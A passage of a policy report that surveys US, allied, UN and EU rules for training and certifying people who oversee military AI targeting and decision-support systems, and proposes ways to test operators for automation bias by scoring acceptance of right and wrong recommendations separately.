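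The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, approved in June, focuses on design. It would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each target selection. A separate Senate bill published by GovInfo has the strongest training requirements. Commanders and operators who supervise autonomous weapons or AI capabilities would have to be "rigorously trained" and regularly assessed on how well they identify targets by hand.

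None of these proposals is in force. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the annual defence bill in July, when a procedural motion got 50 votes to 46, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to what the Pentagon requires of itself.

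### Rules outside the United States

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has the best wording on who needs training. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. That wording covers decision support as well as weapons, and people above the operator. It is less clear whether it covers a commander who approves a strike without knowing that AI helped choose the target. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is voluntary.

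A group of government experts at the United Nations has been drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The May 2025 version, a draft for negotiation, calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Training would be an obvious measure, but so would a better display. Because the text concerns autonomous weapons, it would not cover an analyst's chatbot.

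Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024, governs AI across the ministry, not just in weapons. It implements the ministry's earlier principles, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The ministry's staff must follow it, but it is internal policy, not an act of Parliament.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about human oversight. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies also have a more general duty concerning AI literacy among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties and replacing the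 companies' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy training.

The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states keep control of their own defence under the EU's division of powers. Its oversight duties can apply to a hospital where software marks growths during a colonoscopy, but not to a targeting cell in the same country. Member states could still use the act's description of a competent overseer in a military rule with few changes.

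| Rule | Who needs preparation | Does it cover decision support? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders; a certificate for operators only | Only within a weapon system | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it |
| Political Declaration | People who use military AI or approve its use | Yes | Voluntary |
| UN draft of May 2025 | Not specified in the clause on automation bias | No | Draft |
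| JSP 936 | People who need to understand a system and its outputs | Yes | Internal British policy |
| EU AI Act | People who oversee high-risk systems; staff in general | Yes, in civilian use | Law, but excludes military use |

### Courses that US law and policy have ordered

Congress has already passed one firm training requirement, but it covers AI's security risks rather than its opacity. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")* (2025), the Pentagon must add the security problems of AI to its mandatory cybersecurity course by 18 December 2026, a year after the law's enactment. The same law requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the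 risks the policy must address, such as poisoned training data, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and unauthorised access. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* adds that the policy must include workforce training.

This will reach a very large number of people because the cybersecurity course is compulsory for service members and civilian employees. It could teach an analyst not to paste classified signals intelligence into a commercial chatbot, but it need not teach them to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest.

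The law also set up a team to write standards for how AI models perform and how to test them. No equivalent provision covers the people who use the models, so the Pentagon may have a good estimate of the system's accuracy (*a*) but no estimate of how often its operators accept right advice (*r*) or wrong advice (*w*).

NSPM-11 comes closer to what operators need. It ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum" within 120 days, by 3 October. Relevant personnel are to learn to use AI systems in line with official guidance and to stay literate about the most advanced AI, including its capabilities and limits. In experiments, this kind of general knowledge about AI mostly changed how much advice people accepted and how well informed they felt. The memorandum leaves the curriculum's length and assessment to the agencies, which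 could still include practice on particular systems.

NSPM-11 also ordered a policy for AI in national security systems that is as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, and this clause may matter more in the end. The civilian rules, in a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, require agencies to train and assess the people who act on the output of high-impact AI. If the new policy included that duty, it would apply to decision support whether or not anyone classed it as a weapon.

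### What people receive

West Point gives the fullest account of a curriculum. All cadets, including those who study English or political science, learn core skills in working with AI, and a "structured, progressive pathway" leads from basic concepts to applied expertise. The academy devoted its 2024–25 academic year to "The Human and the Machine". Cadets also take courses in warfighting and decision making. Kahn and colleagues do not say how many hours of AI teaching cadets receive.

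Officers already in headquarters are harder to reach. Hochfellner (2026) writes in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that training for the operational level, where staffs turn strategic aims into campaigns, is not yet systematically designed to build competence with AI. The article recommends simulated planning exercises with compulsory periods of reflection to reduce automation bias. These exercises resemble the Navy's replays after the *Vincennes* and would let staff officers practice on the kind of problem they handle in their own work. Hochfellner's assessment of current training is an informed observer's judgment and is not based on a count of courses.

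The situation in the Pentagon's own offices seems similar. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) describes the staff who write papers, prepare briefings and coordinate between offices. Software to automate much of this work exists, but the guidance needed to use it widely does not. Canter, who has done the job in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, favours automating more of it. He warns, however, that too much automation would weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability, and that uneven adoption would leave teams that depend on each other working at very different speeds. An office that receives ten AI-written papers from a faster one will not have time to check them, however well trained its staff are.

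The Pentagon has also offered courses for ordinary users, and it promised free training to all employees when it opened its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. The same month, the Army announced a career field for officers who specialise in AI. These specialists can test systems and explain their weaknesses to others, but they will not be there to help every analyst who gets a wrong label.

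Audits have not established how well this training works. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not formally defined and identified its AI workforce. That finding concerned people with AI jobs, who are much easier to count than people who use AI in other jobs. Since the Pentagon had not identified its AI workforce, it probably did not know what share of these other users had been trained or how many could catch an error.

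### Training and the push for faster adoption

The same documents that call for training also call for fast deployment. NSPM-11 criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay". The House draft aims to put new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds, although the Senate committee wants to make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

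These aims do not have to conflict. The 30-day target is for general platforms, and the House draft keeps the existing requirements for testing. NSPM-11 also orders standard methods of testing and calls for reliable and controllable AI. But a vendor can release a new model to every user at once, while each user has to learn separately where it fails. If the 80,000 people who CSIS believes use Maven each took a one-hour test after an update, the tests would take 80,000 working hours, or about 40 people's full-time work for a year. With monthly updates, they would take about 480 people's full-time work each year.

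It could save most of that effort by retesting only people whose decisions can lead to a strike, and only when an update has changed where the system makes errors. The test offices have to find the new errors, so cutting their budgets would make training more expensive or less accurate.

Ryseff would start training earlier instead of slowing adoption. He proposes using prototypes in exercises, with precautions such as a minimum distance between soldiers and robotic vehicles, so that people learn how the systems behave before they depend on them. He argues that waiting for mature tools could leave soldiers learning to use them in combat. This is sensible as long as soldiers also learn how the finished system differs from the prototype.

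### Attendance, knowledge and performance

A course can produce three kinds of evidence. An attendance record shows that a soldier was there. A knowledge test shows that the soldier can state, for example, that a network makes more mistakes in low sun. A performance test shows whether the soldier accepts the network's right labels and rejects its wrong ones. The first two are easy to collect, but they are poor substitutes for the third. In the Wikipedia experiment, people who had written accurate rules did not always follow them, and the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice despite completing their course.

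Even a performance test can mislead if it produces a single score. Suppose three operators take a test with a system that is right 90% of the time. As before, letting a wrong recommendation through does ten units of harm, and stopping a right one does one unit.

| Operator | *r* | *w* | Accuracy | Harm per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 100 |
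| Suspicious of everything | 0.70 | 0.40 | 69% | 67 |
| Tells right from wrong | 0.95 | 0.30 | 92.5% | 34.5 |

With a pass mark of 85%, the operator who approves everything gets a certificate, and the suspicious one fails despite doing less harm. Certificates should therefore list *r* and *w* separately, and commanders should set the minimum for each according to the damage each kind of mistake would do.

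Measuring *w* with any confidence takes many cases. An operator who accepts six of 20 wrong labels has an estimated *w* of 30%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If the operator accepts 30 of 100, the range narrows to 21% to 40%. At 90 seconds per picture and a realistic error rate of 10%, a test with 20 wrong labels takes five hours, and one with 100 takes 25 hours. Examiners could save time by making half the labels wrong, but that would distort candidates' expectations, as it can in training.

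One solution is to spread the test over many ordinary training sessions and add up the results. Another is to certify the cell as well as each analyst. If 20 analysts each judge 20 wrong labels, the 400 cases are enough to estimate the cell's average to within about five percentage points. A commander could then know about what share of wrong labels the cell misses, even if the estimates for individual analysts remained imprecise.

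The manual assessments in the Senate bill would measure how well people identify targets without help, which is useful for showing whether unaided skill is fading. But the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment would have passed such a test easily, and wrong suggestions still misled them. To measure how far the system can mislead someone, examiners would need to add a second part with similar pictures, some labelled rightly and some wrongly, and see how much accuracy drops on the wrongly labelled ones.

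Neither part would measure the other half of automation bias, which is missing problems that the system fails to flag. The test needs to include pictures in which the network has failed to mark a launcher, and to score separately how many of those launchers the analyst finds. It should also run at the pace of real operations, and the certificate should state the system version and conditions it covers.

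Staff officers and commanders need a different test, because they do not judge labels. In an exercise, an instructor could insert a target entry based on seven-year-old images and record who asks for the date, who orders vetting and whether the strike goes ahead. The whole chain gets a single *w*, the share of false targets that pass every review. The false entries would have to stay on a separate training network, because one that reached a real database could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

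The present directive lets the services decide what their certificates require, so they could adopt tests like these under it. The tests would also need realistic errors. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures and near misses, and instructors could use an episode recorded there, like that of the Chinese ship, in the next course.
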